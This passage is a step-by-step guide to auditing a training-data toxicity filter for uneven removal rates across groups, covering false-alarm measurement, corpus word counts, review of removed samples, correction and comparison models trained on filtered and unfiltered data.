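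2. **Measure false alarms.** Run the filter on these documents and divide each group's removal rate by the rate for a comparison group. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate usually takes about 2,300 documents per group, but a gap as large as 6% against 42% shows up in a few dozen.
3. **Compare the whole corpus.** Count relevant words before and after filtering, as OpenAI did with its captions in a few minutes. This can reveal groups that the first list left out, though it will miss dialects that no single word identifies.
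4. **Read what the filter removed.** Sample deleted documents from each affected group. If most are what the filter was meant to catch, the higher removal rate may be justified. Otherwise, find the words or training examples responsible.
5. **Correct and repeat.** Drop ambiguous words, relabel examples, change the threshold, add suitable replacement text or reweight what remains. Then measure both the false alarms and the harmful text that gets through, since fixing one can worsen the other.

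If the budget allows, the developer can then train two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, and compare their losses on new text from each group.
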